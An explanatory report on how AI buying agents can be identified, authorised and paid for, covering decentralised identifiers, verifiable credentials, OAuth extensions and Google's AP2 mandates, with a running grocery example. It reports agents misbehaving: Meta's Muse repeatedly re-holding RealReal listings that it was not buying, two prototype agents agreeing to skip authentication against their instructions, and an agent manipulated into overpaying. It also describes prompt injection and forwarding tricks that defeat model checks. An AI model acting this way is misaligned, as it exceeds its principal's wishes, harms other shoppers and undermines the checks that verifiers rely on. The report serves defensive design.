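# Letting AI Agents Buy for People and Companies: The Identity and Credential Systems This Requires

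## What a buying agent has to prove

A buying agent is software, driven by a language model, that selects goods and pays for them on behalf of a person or company, its principal. If asked for running shoes under $120, it will search several shops, compare prices, fill in the delivery form and pay. Online shops, banks and identity systems were designed for a human buyer who looks at a basket and presses a button. The press showed the shop that someone wanted these goods at this price, and it gave the bank a chance to check that the buyer was the cardholder. An agent can press the same button, but that does not by itself show that a person chose these goods at this price, or that the cardholder is there to be checked.

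Six parties take part in a typical order. The principal wants the goods, the buying agent shops for them, the agent provider builds or runs the agent, and the shop sells the goods. The card issuer is the bank that gave the principal the payment card. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the card issuer and the shop's bank and writes the rules that both follow. Each party sees only part of what happened. The shop sees the basket but not the principal's instruction to the agent. The card issuer sees the shop's name and an amount, and usually no basket. The agent provider has the instruction, but card payments have no routine way of passing it on. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes this instruction as the new information that agents add to a payment.

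### Use in late 2026

Meta released a personal agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the early figures that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave analysts on a call on 21 October. He said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. A quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Spending exceeded expectations by so much that Meta had to work with Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits in the first week. These are Meta's own figures about a product it is promoting. Some people who set up an agent may not have bought anything, a few flights can raise the average considerably, and without a count of purchases outsiders cannot work out how much money passes through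 the agent.

In May, before Muse existed, Mastercard's *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world* put agents' share of global e-commerce at about 0.4% by volume and 0.2% by value, citing a benchmark by the firm Presenc AI. If volume means the number of orders, the average agent order was worth about half the average online order. Growth has not been steady. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and had scaled it back by March 2026, after merchants complained that too few shoppers went on to buy. In Europe, Visa announced live purchases by agents in July 2026, according to *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk written for Nordic merchants.

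More people would let an agent search for products than would let it pay, though the size of the gap depends on how the survey is worded. PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of a payments news site, found that 56% of consumers would let agents search for and compare products, and 37% would let them authorise payments. Accenture, the consultancy, asked 26,000 people in 16 countries about something closer to full delegation, an agent that buys independently within guardrails the consumer sets. Only 9% were open to that, according to the results as reprinted by Mastercard. The "one in ten" figure in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) seems to come from Accenture as well, so it is probably not a second confirmation. In a *Vogue Business* survey cited in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026), only 31% would outsource shopping to an agent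 even if it understood their taste, and 72% would not share card details with AI.

### Why passwords, stored cards and bot checks fail

The quickest way to let an agent shop for a person or company (the principal) is to give it the principal's password. The agent signs in to the shop's site as the principal and can do whatever the principal can, including changing the delivery address, reading years of past orders, and spending from any card on file. The shop's records show an ordinary login. If the principal set the agent a budget, the shop doesn't receive that limit, and the usual way to revoke the agent's access is to change the password.

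Meta has dealt with part of this danger. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, and a separate program called Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Users can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported. But Meta enforces these limits inside its own systems, so a shop that receives a login in the principal's name cannot check them and may not know they exist.

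A stored card has the same fault, because its number works at almost any shop, for any goods, up to the credit limit. Payment companies now offer a narrower substitute, a payment token, which works only under set conditions. Stripe has announced that Muse pays through Link, Stripe's wallet, and that Link issues a single-use virtual card tied to the approved purchase when a business does not accept Link directly. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* lists three controls, on amount, currency and merchant, so a thief who copied such a card would get very little out of it. But these controls do not restrict which goods the agent buys, so a card approved for $84 of nappies could also pay for $84 of gin from the same merchant.

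A person also has to approve the issue of each single-use card. When Stripe described the wallet, every request needed the person's review, and standing spending limits were still a plan. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) found in late November that Meta likewise required a separate approval for each purchase, even where the shopper had already connected the store and saved a payment method. Having the shopper approve each purchase from a phone notification is a sensible place to start, and it takes almost no effort for one $200 purchase, but for a household's weekly shop it defeats much of the purpose of using an agent. It may also stop working as a safeguard, since Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios that people who face too many requests begin to approve them by reflex.

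Shops use bot checks, which are puzzles and behavioural tests, to tell human visitors from software and keep the software out. That division was useful when the software was mostly scrapers and ticket touts' bots, but it is wrong for an agent sent by a good customer. If the agent fails the check, the shop loses a sale, and if it passes, the shop mistakes it for a human. Retailers have settled on different policies, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reported in December that even retailers that admit agents have trouble connecting an agent's visit to a later sale.

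Other shop rules depend on human impatience. The RealReal, a second-hand luxury site, holds an item for 20 minutes once a shopper puts it in the cart. *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a test in which Mia Sato, a reporter for *The Verge*, asked Muse to put ten listings in a cart. Muse put them back in the cart each time the hold expired, which kept them from other shoppers for hours, although Sato did not mean to buy any of them. Few people would sit at a screen doing that, but Muse had no reason to stop. A puzzle to screen out bots as they entered the site would not have helped, because the problem was what the agent did once inside.

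According to Mastercard, the current payment system assumes that a transaction has a clear beginning and end, that valid credentials together with normal-looking behaviour are a fair sign of a legitimate buyer, and that a human is either present or has approved that particular payment in advance. None of these assumptions holds for an agent with a monthly budget.

### Ana's groceries

Ana, a hypothetical shopper in Accenture's 9%, wants an agent to buy her groceries without asking her each time. The agent may spend up to $300 a month, and only at Northside Grocers and Hill Street Market. Some of her orders include wine.

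Even this simple delegation raises problems. Suppose the agent spends $180 at Northside and $150 at Hill Street in the same month. Each order is well under the $300 limit, but the total is $330, and only a party that sees both orders can catch the overspending. To sell the wine, a shop also has to know that Ana is old enough, which no property of the agent can establish. If Ana cancels the arrangement on the 20th, a shop that checked her permission on the 1st will keep honouring it unless somebody tells the shop about the cancellation.

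Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation establishes what they may do. Northside could be certain that it is dealing with Ana's agent and still not know whether the agent may buy wine. It could also receive a genuine permission from Ana and not know whether the software presenting it is the software she meant. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys (cryptographic sign-ins that replace passwords), makes this distinction in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Passkeys establish who a person is, but an agent also needs proof that this person authorised it, and within what financial limits. Shikiar's precedent is OAuth, the standard that lets someone give a printing app access to their photo album without giving it their password, and payments need an equivalent.

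### Signatures, credentials and wallets

Most of the proposed equivalents use the same few cryptographic parts.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. If the function is secure, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If someone changes "2 bottles of wine" to "3 bottles of wine" in Ana's order, a shop that kept the original hash can detect the change by hashing the order again and comparing the two.

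A digital signature shows that a particular key was used to sign a particular text. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. In a common scheme, Ana's agent signs an order by computing `signature = Sign(private key, Hash(order))`. Northside then runs `Verify(public key, Hash(order), signature)`, which succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for that exact order. A successful check does not show that the order was a good idea or that Ana wanted it.

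A public key doesn't by itself show whose it is, so an agent can publish its key under a decentralised identifier, or DID. A DID such as `did:example:anas-agent` leads to a short document that lists the agent's public key. Northside looks up the document and sends the agent a random number, which the agent signs and returns. If the signature matches the listed key, the agent controls the DID, and no central account provider had to vouch for it. But anyone can make a DID in seconds, so controlling one doesn't show who runs the agent or whom it serves.

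For that, the shop needs a statement from someone it already trusts. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement of this kind. A government office, the credential issuer, signs the statement that Ana is over 21, and Ana, the holder, keeps it. Northside, the verifier, checks the signature against the office's public key without having to contact the office. Ana can also sign her own statement, a delegation credential, that lists her agent's public key, the two grocers, the $300 limit and an end date. Checking a signature exposes forgery and tampering but doesn't show whether the source is reliable. Birch warns that if the chain of authority behind a company's agent begins with a shell company, the agent's credential can be properly signed and still not identify anyone real.

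An identity wallet is an application, usually on a phone, that stores credentials and keys and presents them with the holder's approval. When Northside requests proof of age, the wallet shows Ana the request and sends the proof after she taps to accept.

Ana's official credential probably also contains her name, address and date of birth, which a grocer doesn't need to sell her wine. Selective disclosure lets her show one statement and withhold the rest. In one common method, the credential issuer adds a random string, called a salt, to each statement, hashes each statement with its salt, and signs the list of hashes. Ana sends Northside the signed list, the statement "over 21" and its salt. Northside hashes the statement with the salt and checks that the result is in the list. Without the salts, a shop could hash every date in the past hundred years, about 36,500 of them, and see which one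 matched the hash of her birthday. One weakness of this method is that the issuer's signature is the same at every showing, so two shops that compare records can recognise Ana unless her wallet uses a fresh copy of the credential each time.

A credential is a file, so a thief can copy it. If Northside's database leaks, someone else may have Ana's delegation credential. Binding the credential to the agent's key prevents a thief from using the file alone. The credential identifies the agent's public key, and the shop accepts it only with a new signature, made with the matching private key, over the shop's name and a new random number. A thief without the private key can't make that signature, and an old signature won't work because it covers a different number. Binding doesn't help if the thief also steals the private key. It also doesn't stop prompt injection, in which someone plants text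 on a web page to change what the agent does, because the legitimate agent then signs the wrong order with its own key.

### The six questions

Birch splits the merchant's old question, who placed this order, into three: which agent placed it, whom the agent acts for, and whether they really told it to do this. The third question includes several others. Ana told her agent to buy groceries, but she may have withdrawn that permission yesterday. She also never told it to buy forty tins of anchovies, although anchovies are groceries and forty tins cost less than $300. Separating these questions and adding one about the money gives six to settle for any purchase by an agent.

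1. Which agent is this? Northside needs to tell Ana's agent from a scraper, and from another agent that borrows its name.
2. Whom does it act for? Somebody's account will pay, and for the wine that somebody has to be of age.
3. What may it buy? Ana's answer is groceries, from two shops, up to $300 a month. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol the signed form of such an answer is a mandate.
4. Is that permission still in force? It may have expired, Ana may have revoked it, or earlier orders may have used up the month's money.
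5. Does the purchase fit what the principal wanted? Mastercard recounts a viral TikTok video in which an agent, under manipulation, agrees to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. Ana's limit would stop that loaf and let through one at $290.
6. Who bears the loss if it does not? Ana, the agent provider, the shop and the card issuer could each end up paying for the $290 loaf, and a valid signature on the order does not by itself decide among them.

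## Giving an agent its own identifier and credentials: research prototypes

Ana can sign a statement that her agent may spend $300 a month on groceries, but the statement has to identify the agent in a way Northside can check. Researchers have worked on two ways to do this. One gives the agent its own decentralised identifier (DID) and verifiable credentials. The other extends the login systems websites already use, so that a company such as Google would vouch for Ana's agent much as it now vouches for Ana when she presses "Sign in with Google".

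### How two agents check each other

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, Technical University of Berlin, 2025) describes a small system in which agents from two organisations, with two agents each, authenticate each other. The team built one pair with LangChain and the other with AutoGen, two common toolkits for building agents, because agents that meet in practice will often run on different software. All four agents used language models from OpenAI.

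Each agent has a DID and a wallet that holds its private key. In the prototype, the wallet was a set of files on disk. The DID document, which contains the matching public key, is stored on a distributed ledger. This is a database that several organisations run jointly so that none of them can rewrite it alone. The team used a public test ledger that the Province of British Columbia operates. Any agent can read any document on the ledger, but only the holder of a DID's private key can change that DID's document. The document contains no name or other fact about the agent.

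Those facts come in credentials. When an organisation deploys a new agent, its deployment program signs a basic credential that identifies it as an agent and little else. The deployment program keeps its public key off the ledger, so only agents inside the organisation can check this credential. The new agent therefore presents it to another agent in the organisation, one that only issues credentials. The two authenticate each other, and the issuing agent signs a fuller credential that can list the new agent's role, abilities and permissions. Outsiders can check this second credential because the issuing agent's public key is on the ledger.

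In a shopping version, Ana's agent provider could be one organisation and Northside the other. Their agents would then exchange these messages:

1. Ana's agent opens a conversation over Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's common message format for agents, and Northside's agent asks for its credentials.
2. Ana's agent takes the fuller credential from its wallet, wraps it in a message called a presentation, signs the presentation with its private key and sends it.
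3. Northside's agent reads the DID in the presentation, fetches the DID document from the ledger and checks the signature. If the signature matches, the sender controls that DID.
4. Northside's agent fetches the credential issuer's public key from the ledger and checks the credential inside. The signature must be valid, the credential must be about the same DID, and the credential issuer must be one that Northside trusts.
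5. The two agents swap roles. Northside's agent presents its own credential, so that Ana's agent knows it has not reached an impostor.

Northside can use cryptography to check everything here except whether to trust the credential issuer. An agent provider could sign a favorable credential for any software, so Northside has to decide in advance which issuers it will accept. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open who should draw up that list, but they suggest that the European Union's official lists of trusted identity services could be adapted for agents. The prototype also did not include a purchase. Its agents proved facts about themselves, but no person signed a permission to buy anything.

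### When the language model ran the checks

An ordinary program would carry out those five steps in a fixed order. The Berlin team instead described the procedure in English in each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else, and let the language model run it. Separate tools did the cryptography, but the model decided which tool to call, what to pass to it and when the procedure was over. Part of the reason was flexibility. The design lets credentials contain free text or images, which a fixed program could not interpret. (It would also give an attacker one more place to hide a prompt injection.)

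The team ran the in-house procedure (authentication, then the issue of a fuller credential) 100 times per model in each toolkit, and the exchange between organisations 10 times per model. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions, which newer models have since outperformed. GPT-4.1 completed nearly all the AutoGen runs and exchanges between organisations, but only a small share of the LangChain runs, although the prompts were almost the same.

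Most of the failures would have left Ana without groceries that evening but would not have let anyone steal from her. Agents asked again for data they already had, or kept waiting for data after authentication had succeeded. In several runs, the model dropped or misspelled a field while copying a credential from one message to the next, so the signature no longer matched.

In a more serious failure, one agent failed to authenticate itself while a credential was being prepared. The two agents then agreed in their messages that authentication in one direction was enough, and the issuing agent issued the credential, against its instructions. This happened once in more than 800 runs, with nobody attacking the system. An attacker could send messages that argue for skipping the step, and could try thousands of times. Newer models would probably copy fields more accurately, but a fixed program can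 be written to issue nothing until both signatures verify, regardless of the messages it receives. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues now plan to move credential handling into ordinary code and leave the model only the decisions that need judgement, such as whether to share a credential at all.

### Checking the model and its tools

A Berlin-style credential applies to whatever software holds the key. If Ana's agent provider replaced the model behind her agent with a cheaper one, the key and the DID would stay the same and Northside would not notice the change. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap in *AgentDID* with a system that examines the agent's model and tools as well as its key.

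The controller, the person or company that sets up the agent, first creates two key pairs. The agent uses an operational key for everyday signing. The controller keeps an administrative key, which alone can change the agent's decentralized identifier (DID) document. If someone steals the operational key from a running agent, the controller can replace that key and keep the same DID. The DID is registered on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger.

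A credential issuer then examines the agent before signing anything. It asks the controller to confirm in a signed statement that the agent is theirs, sends a test query to each tool the agent claims to have, and runs standard benchmarks, whose scores go into the credential. To find out which language model the agent uses, it looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's choice of words. Whoever runs the model has a private parameter that produces the pattern, and anyone can test for it with a public one:

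`text = Watermark(private parameter, prompt)`

`Detect(public parameter, text) = true or false`

The credential issuer sends the agent a new prompt, runs `Detect` on the answer and accepts the agent's claim about its model if `Detect` returns true.

When the agent later deals with a shop, the shop sends it a random number, and the agent returns its credentials in a signed presentation that includes the number. The shop checks the signatures, the number and the expiry dates, and checks that the credential issuers are on its own list of trusted issuers. It can then run two live tests. In the readiness probe, the agent does a small task, such as summarising a passage, looking up the date and computing the hash of the passage. The shop computes the same hash and uses a second language model to judge the rest of the answer. In the context check, the agent and the shop each hash their conversation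 so far and compare the results. If the agent has lost the message in which Northside said the wine was out of stock, the hashes will differ.

Xu and colleagues measured the time, money and storage this requires. Registering a DID took 15.37 seconds on a test version of Ethereum, and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices for the year to November 2025. Each credential takes up 1.23 kilobytes. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the blockchain. The readiness probe took about as long, mostly because of the language model, and the context check took under a second. Together, these three steps took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran them or fifty pairs did so at once. That is fast enough for a weekly grocery order, but a test with fifty pairs is weaker evidence of how the system would perform with the millions of agents it is meant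 to serve.

These measurements cover speed and cost, not whether the checks would catch a dishonest agent. The paper reports no test of the watermark check. Even a perfect watermark detector could be fooled, because an agent running a cheap model could forward the credential issuer's prompt to the genuine model and return the watermarked answer. The same trick works on the readiness probe. Xu and colleagues give a security proof, but it defines readiness by what an outsider can observe, so a forwarded answer passes. The watermark check also happens when the credential is issued, so if the agent provider changes the model the next day, the credential remains valid until it expires.

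Other researchers have tried to tie identity more closely to the software. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) object to an earlier design that relies on a credential issuer to vouch for the hash of the model in the DID document. An attacker who took over the issuer could have it vouch for a different model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with a recorded profile. That should expose a crude swap, but a model altered only to favour one brand of wine might well stay within its profile.

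*VET Your Agent* (2025) makes the identifier itself depend on the software. A document describes the agent's core and each of its tools, together with the information needed to verify their outputs, and the identifier is the hash of that document:

`agent ID = Hash(core and its check, each tool and its check)`

Any change to a listed part produces a new identifier. A shop would know which configuration it was meant to be dealing with, but Northside would no longer recognize Ana's agent after each update. *InterSAGE* (2026) keeps the parts separate and attaches one signature each for the developer, the code package, the operator and the context. A thief who steals the operator's login secret then can't substitute other code under the same credential without being detected.

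Copying is harder to deal with. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that two deployments of the same model weights have the same identity at the model level, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying an agent to particular hardware. A DID distinguishes the original agent from a copy that lacks the private key, but if someone copies the key along with the software, both agents pass as Ana's.

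Even a flawless check of the software would not establish how the agent will behave. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, and a prompt injection changes what an agent does without changing its weights, tools or key. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential about what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly argues that the web's new identity layer will show sites who is visiting but not whether to let them in. For a grocer, evidence about the model is probably less useful than having someone accountable for the agent and a spending limit that is enforced whichever model is running.

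### Adding agents to existing logins

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) favors building on protocols that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant limited access to an account without sharing a password, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is. An OpenID provider, the company that runs the login, signs a short digital statement called an ID token, which tells a website who has logged in.

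In this design, Ana logs in to her OpenID provider, registers her agent there and signs a permission for it. The agent can then present three tokens. One is Ana's ID token, which ordinary logins already use, and the other two are new.

| Token | Who signs it | Contents in Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | OpenID provider | The account holder is Ana |
| Agent-ID token | OpenID provider | The agent's identifier, with optional details such as its abilities, limits and documentation |
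| Delegation token | Ana | References to the other two tokens, the two grocers, the $300 monthly limit, an end date, and an address for checking whether Ana has revoked the permission |

The references, which can be hashes, tie the set together. If someone swaps in another agent's ID token, its hash won't match the one Ana signed, and Northside rejects the order.

The rule about groceries needs a precise form too. South and colleagues consider plain English too ambiguous to enforce and too easy to subvert through prompt injection. They suggest having a language model draft a structured rule from Ana's words, which Ana reviews and ordinary software then enforces. They acknowledge that she may miss a translation error in a long rule, but she has to check the rule only once rather than at every purchase.

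A simpler version needs only one token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes an access token that identifies the user in a field called `sub` and the agent in one called `act`. Northside's records then show which agent placed the order on Ana's behalf, which they would not if the agent had logged in with her password.

South and colleagues present a design without a measured prototype, and they acknowledge its drawbacks. Ana would have to sign in separately for every shop, much as people reconnect each account in a new email program. She would also need her own key to sign the delegation token, which an ordinary login doesn't give her. However, the design inherits well-tested methods for renewing and revoking tokens, which verifiable credentials would have to reproduce at scale. South and colleagues expect mixed systems to be the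 most practical, with an OpenID token that contains a verifiable credential, or the reverse.

According to the OpenID Foundation paper that South edited, OAuth works well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and its user is present, but may fall short when the agent crosses between organisations or works unattended. Ana's agent does both when it orders from Northside while she is asleep. Revocation is a particular worry because a shop may learn too late that she has cancelled the agent's permission. The paper suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of operations. If Ana's permission covered four orders, the agent could place no more than four, even if the shop learned late that she had cancelled.

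### The dispute over DIDs

The argument about DIDs is older than buying agents. In 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, formally objected to DIDs becoming a web standard. Writing for Mozilla in *response to 'Call for Review'*, Çelik complained that the specification had shown no practical interoperability. He said it relied instead on a registry of more than 50 "methods", or ways of storing and finding DID documents, and that some of these were centralised although DID stands for "decentralised identifier". Sabadello (2021) replied that methods exist to connect different identifier systems, and expected some to become popular and work widely. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, approved DIDs the next year. W3C (2022) compared them with mobile phone numbers, which people can now keep when they change carrier. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny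 and Longley, 2026), an updated version, became a candidate standard in March.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, applies the case against DIDs to agents. A DID certifies only itself, so a shop still needs an outside reason to trust its holder. Most methods depend on a blockchain, which adds delay and another service that can fail. Few people use DIDs, and the payments company Block gave up its DID project, Web5, in late 2024.

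The point about trust is correct, and both prototypes give verifiers a list of trusted credential issuers. But logins have the same problem. Northside would have to choose which OpenID providers to trust, and the OpenID Foundation paper describes a registration method for agent software that gave an identifier to any program that requested one, with no link to a developer or company. The approaches differ more after a shop has decided whom to trust. With a verifiable credential, Northside can check the signature without contacting the credential issuer. In the login design by South and colleagues, two agents with different OpenID providers need those providers to have an existing arrangement. Each agent has to authenticate itself to the other's provider, which then checks with that agent's own provider.

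The measurements of speed conflict. AgentDID needed about 6.5 seconds to authenticate an agent, mostly because of the blockchain. In the Berlin prototype, ledger look-ups and cryptography together took under 1% of the total time. That share is small partly because the language model was so slow, and the two teams also used different ledgers. AgentDID may also have been slower because it starts a separate program to look up a DID. A shop could avoid most look-ups by keeping copies of DID documents, but it might then keep accepting a stolen key after the controller had replaced it.

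Prakash's alternative uses no ledger. An agent's identifier contains a web domain, and the shop fetches the agent's public key from that domain. Checking a simple token took 0.049 milliseconds in the faster of his two programs. That is too short to include fetching anything over the internet, so it is not comparable with AgentDID's 6.5 seconds. DIDs do not strictly need a ledger either. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues mention the Agent Network Protocol, which keeps DID documents on ordinary web servers. Whoever controls the server then controls the identifier, which is the centralisation that Mozilla complained of. So far nobody has shown a system that combines the quick look-ups of a web server with independence from any one operator at scale.

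Adoption favours the login approach. The protocols that agents use most rely on OAuth 2.1 and fairly broad permissions, according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, also supports this approach. It treats an agent like any other software that should use existing standards. The evidence for adoption of DIDs is weaker. *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) reports new members in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's working group on agents, but it is an announcement by a group that promotes DIDs, and new members don't show that shops use them.

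The login approach is ahead but not settled. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes a series of meetings this autumn at which the IETF's OAuth group asked whether its old assumptions still hold for agents. Many agents use neither approach. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security firm Knostic, which found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite from an earlier source, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

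Defenders of DIDs mainly cite their independence. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar suits people with lasting accounts, but not software that others copy and retire within moments, on platforms that don't trust one another. This describes some agents, but not Ana's. A large company runs hers, and could register it and answer questions about it. Independence also depends on who holds the administrative key. If the agent provider keeps it, as a consumer service probably would, Ana can't take the DID with her when she leaves, and she is in much the same position as with a login.

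Key replacement is a better argument for using a DID. If Ana's delegation credential names the agent's public key directly, changing the key requires a new credential. If it names the agent's DID instead, the controller can change the key in the DID document and every credential stays valid, without involving the issuers. This matters more for a company with hundreds of credentials from different organisations than for a shopper with one.

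So an extended login would probably be enough for Ana. DIDs are more useful when an agent must deal with shops that have no arrangement with its provider, or when one agent passes authority to another.

### One identifier or many

If Ana's agent uses the same DID everywhere, Northside and Hill Street could compare records and work out what her household eats, drinks and runs out of, even if neither had asked for her name. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying an agent means for the person behind it, a question she took away from the IETF's latest meeting. The OpenID Foundation paper notes that the records that let an auditor trace an agent's actions also let others build a profile of its user. Xu and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

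With logins, the privacy risk comes from the OpenID provider. It takes part in every sign-in, so it can see which shops Ana's agent visits and when, even if the shops don't share data with each other. South and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of their own proposal.

The usual remedy is a separate identifier for each shop. An OpenID provider can give Northside one identifier for Ana's agent and Hill Street another, which stops the shops from matching them, although the provider still knows both. With DIDs, the agent can create a new identifier for each shop without telling any provider. At AgentDID's prices, creating DIDs for twenty shops would cost about $17.60 and take about five minutes, while a DID method that doesn't use a blockchain would cost almost nothing. Each DID needs its own set of credentials, because showing the same credential at two shops would let them match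 the identifiers again.

The protection is weak for groceries, because both shops deliver to the same address and may charge the same card. It is more useful while the agent is only comparing prices. It also lets an agent that Northside has banned for abuse return under a new identifier. The OpenID Foundation paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs as a solution. These let an agent prove one fact, such as that it has permission, without revealing which agent it is, but they are still difficult to fit into existing standards.

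Separate identifiers also make Ana's monthly limit harder to enforce, because the two grocers could not add up her agent's orders even if they compared records.

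## The Agent Payments Protocol: signed permission to buy

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) begins with a signed permission to buy, which none of the agents in the Berlin prototype carried. It defines how Ana signs this permission, called a mandate, how her agent attaches it to an order, and what the shop and the payment companies must check before any money moves.

Google launched AP2 on 16 September 2025, as Weiss reported in *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins* (2025). More than 60 firms backed the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, when Google handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. A main addition in this version, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, is payments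 made while the user is away. For example, an agent could buy limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

Sixty firms back AP2, but that doesn't mean shoppers use it. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own for *Beyond the Mandate*, a security study from Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit. Google's sample programs simulate the payment companies. All knowledge of AP2 therefore comes from its documents and from test systems.

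### From three mandates to two

The first version had three mandates. An intent mandate recorded what the user asked for, a cart mandate recorded approval of the final basket, and a payment mandate showed the card networks that an agent had placed the order. According to Payments Dive, if the user would be away, the intent mandate also included price limits and timing, and the agent could produce the cart mandate itself once those conditions were met.

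Version 0.2 has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the payment companies. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before there is a basket, and a closed mandate approves one particular order. The old intent and cart mandates roughly became the open and closed forms of the checkout mandate, while the payment mandate gained limits of its own.

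### Five roles

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work of a purchase into five roles.

| AP2's name | What it does | In Ana's order |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Finds the goods, assembles the order and arranges payment | Ana's buying agent |
| Merchant | Sets the price, signs the final order and supplies the goods | Northside Grocers |
| Credential Provider | Holds the card details and releases a payment token | Ana's payment wallet |
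| Merchant Payment Processor | Charges the token on the shop's behalf | Northside's payment company |
| Trusted Surface | Shows Ana what she is approving and obtains her consent | An approval screen on her phone |

(The "credential" in "Credential Provider" is a means of payment, such as a card. It has nothing to do with the verifiable credentials that prove Ana's age.)

Under AP2, a language model is expected to run the buying agent and may also run the shop's side, the payment wallet or the processor, but it must not run the approval screen. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker. If a model drew the approval screen, a sentence planted on a product page might make it display "$70 of groceries" above a mandate for something else. A fixed program that prints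 the contents of the mandate doesn't have this weakness, though it can still have ordinary bugs.

Verification needs the same caution, so ordinary code has to check the mandate even if the shop uses a language model to chat with Ana's agent. Two agents in the Berlin prototype once agreed to skip half of an authentication, which this rule would have prevented.

One company may fill some or all of the five roles. The approval screen can be a part of the agent's own app that runs fixed code, or it can belong to a bank's app, a browser or the phone's operating system. These options are equally acceptable under AP2, although they protect Ana quite differently.

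### A $70 order that Ana approves herself

Suppose Ana wants a vegetable box, coffee and olive oil, and is at home to approve the order. The purchase takes nine steps.

1. Ana tells her agent what she wants, and it assembles a basket at Northside.
2. Northside sends back a signed checkout, which lists the goods, the prices ($28, $17 and $25) and the $70 total. The signature commits Northside to those terms.
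3. The agent asks the payment wallet which cards Ana can use, and picks one.
4. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and passes both to the approval screen.
5. The screen shows Ana the order. She approves it with a fingerprint, and the screen signs both mandates with her key and returns them to the agent.
6. The agent sends the payment mandate to the payment wallet. The wallet checks it, sometimes with the card network's help, and releases a payment token for this purchase.
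7. The agent sends Northside the token and the checkout mandate. Northside compares the mandate with the basket it signed, then asks its processor to take the payment.
8. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and charges the card. Ana's card issuer can still demand its own check, such as a confirmation in her banking app.
9. Northside and the processor each send back a signed receipt.

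When the user approves the finished order, AP2 adds less than its number of steps suggests. The specification notes that an ordinary checkout between the shop and the approval screen can often do the same job. The agent can never approve anything itself, so the shop mostly needs to know that Ana saw the right basket.

### The same order while Ana is at work

Now suppose that on Thursday evening Ana asks for the same groceries, from whichever of her two shops has them, for no more than $80. The agent drafts two open mandates and repeats back to her what it thinks she wants. She approves them on the same kind of screen. In simplified form they look like this:

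```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
  allowed shops      Northside Grocers, Hill Street Market
  items              1 vegetable box  (Northside 310 or Hill Street 52)
                     1 coffee         (Northside 114 or Hill Street 87)
                     1 olive oil      (Northside 208 or Hill Street 19)
  agent public key   K
  expires            Friday 20:00
  signed with        Ana's key

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
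  allowed payees     Northside Grocers, Hill Street Market
  amount             at most 8000 cents (USD)
  allowed card       card ending 4242
  belongs with       Hash(open checkout mandate)
  agent public key   K
  expires            Friday 20:00
  signed with        Ana's key
```

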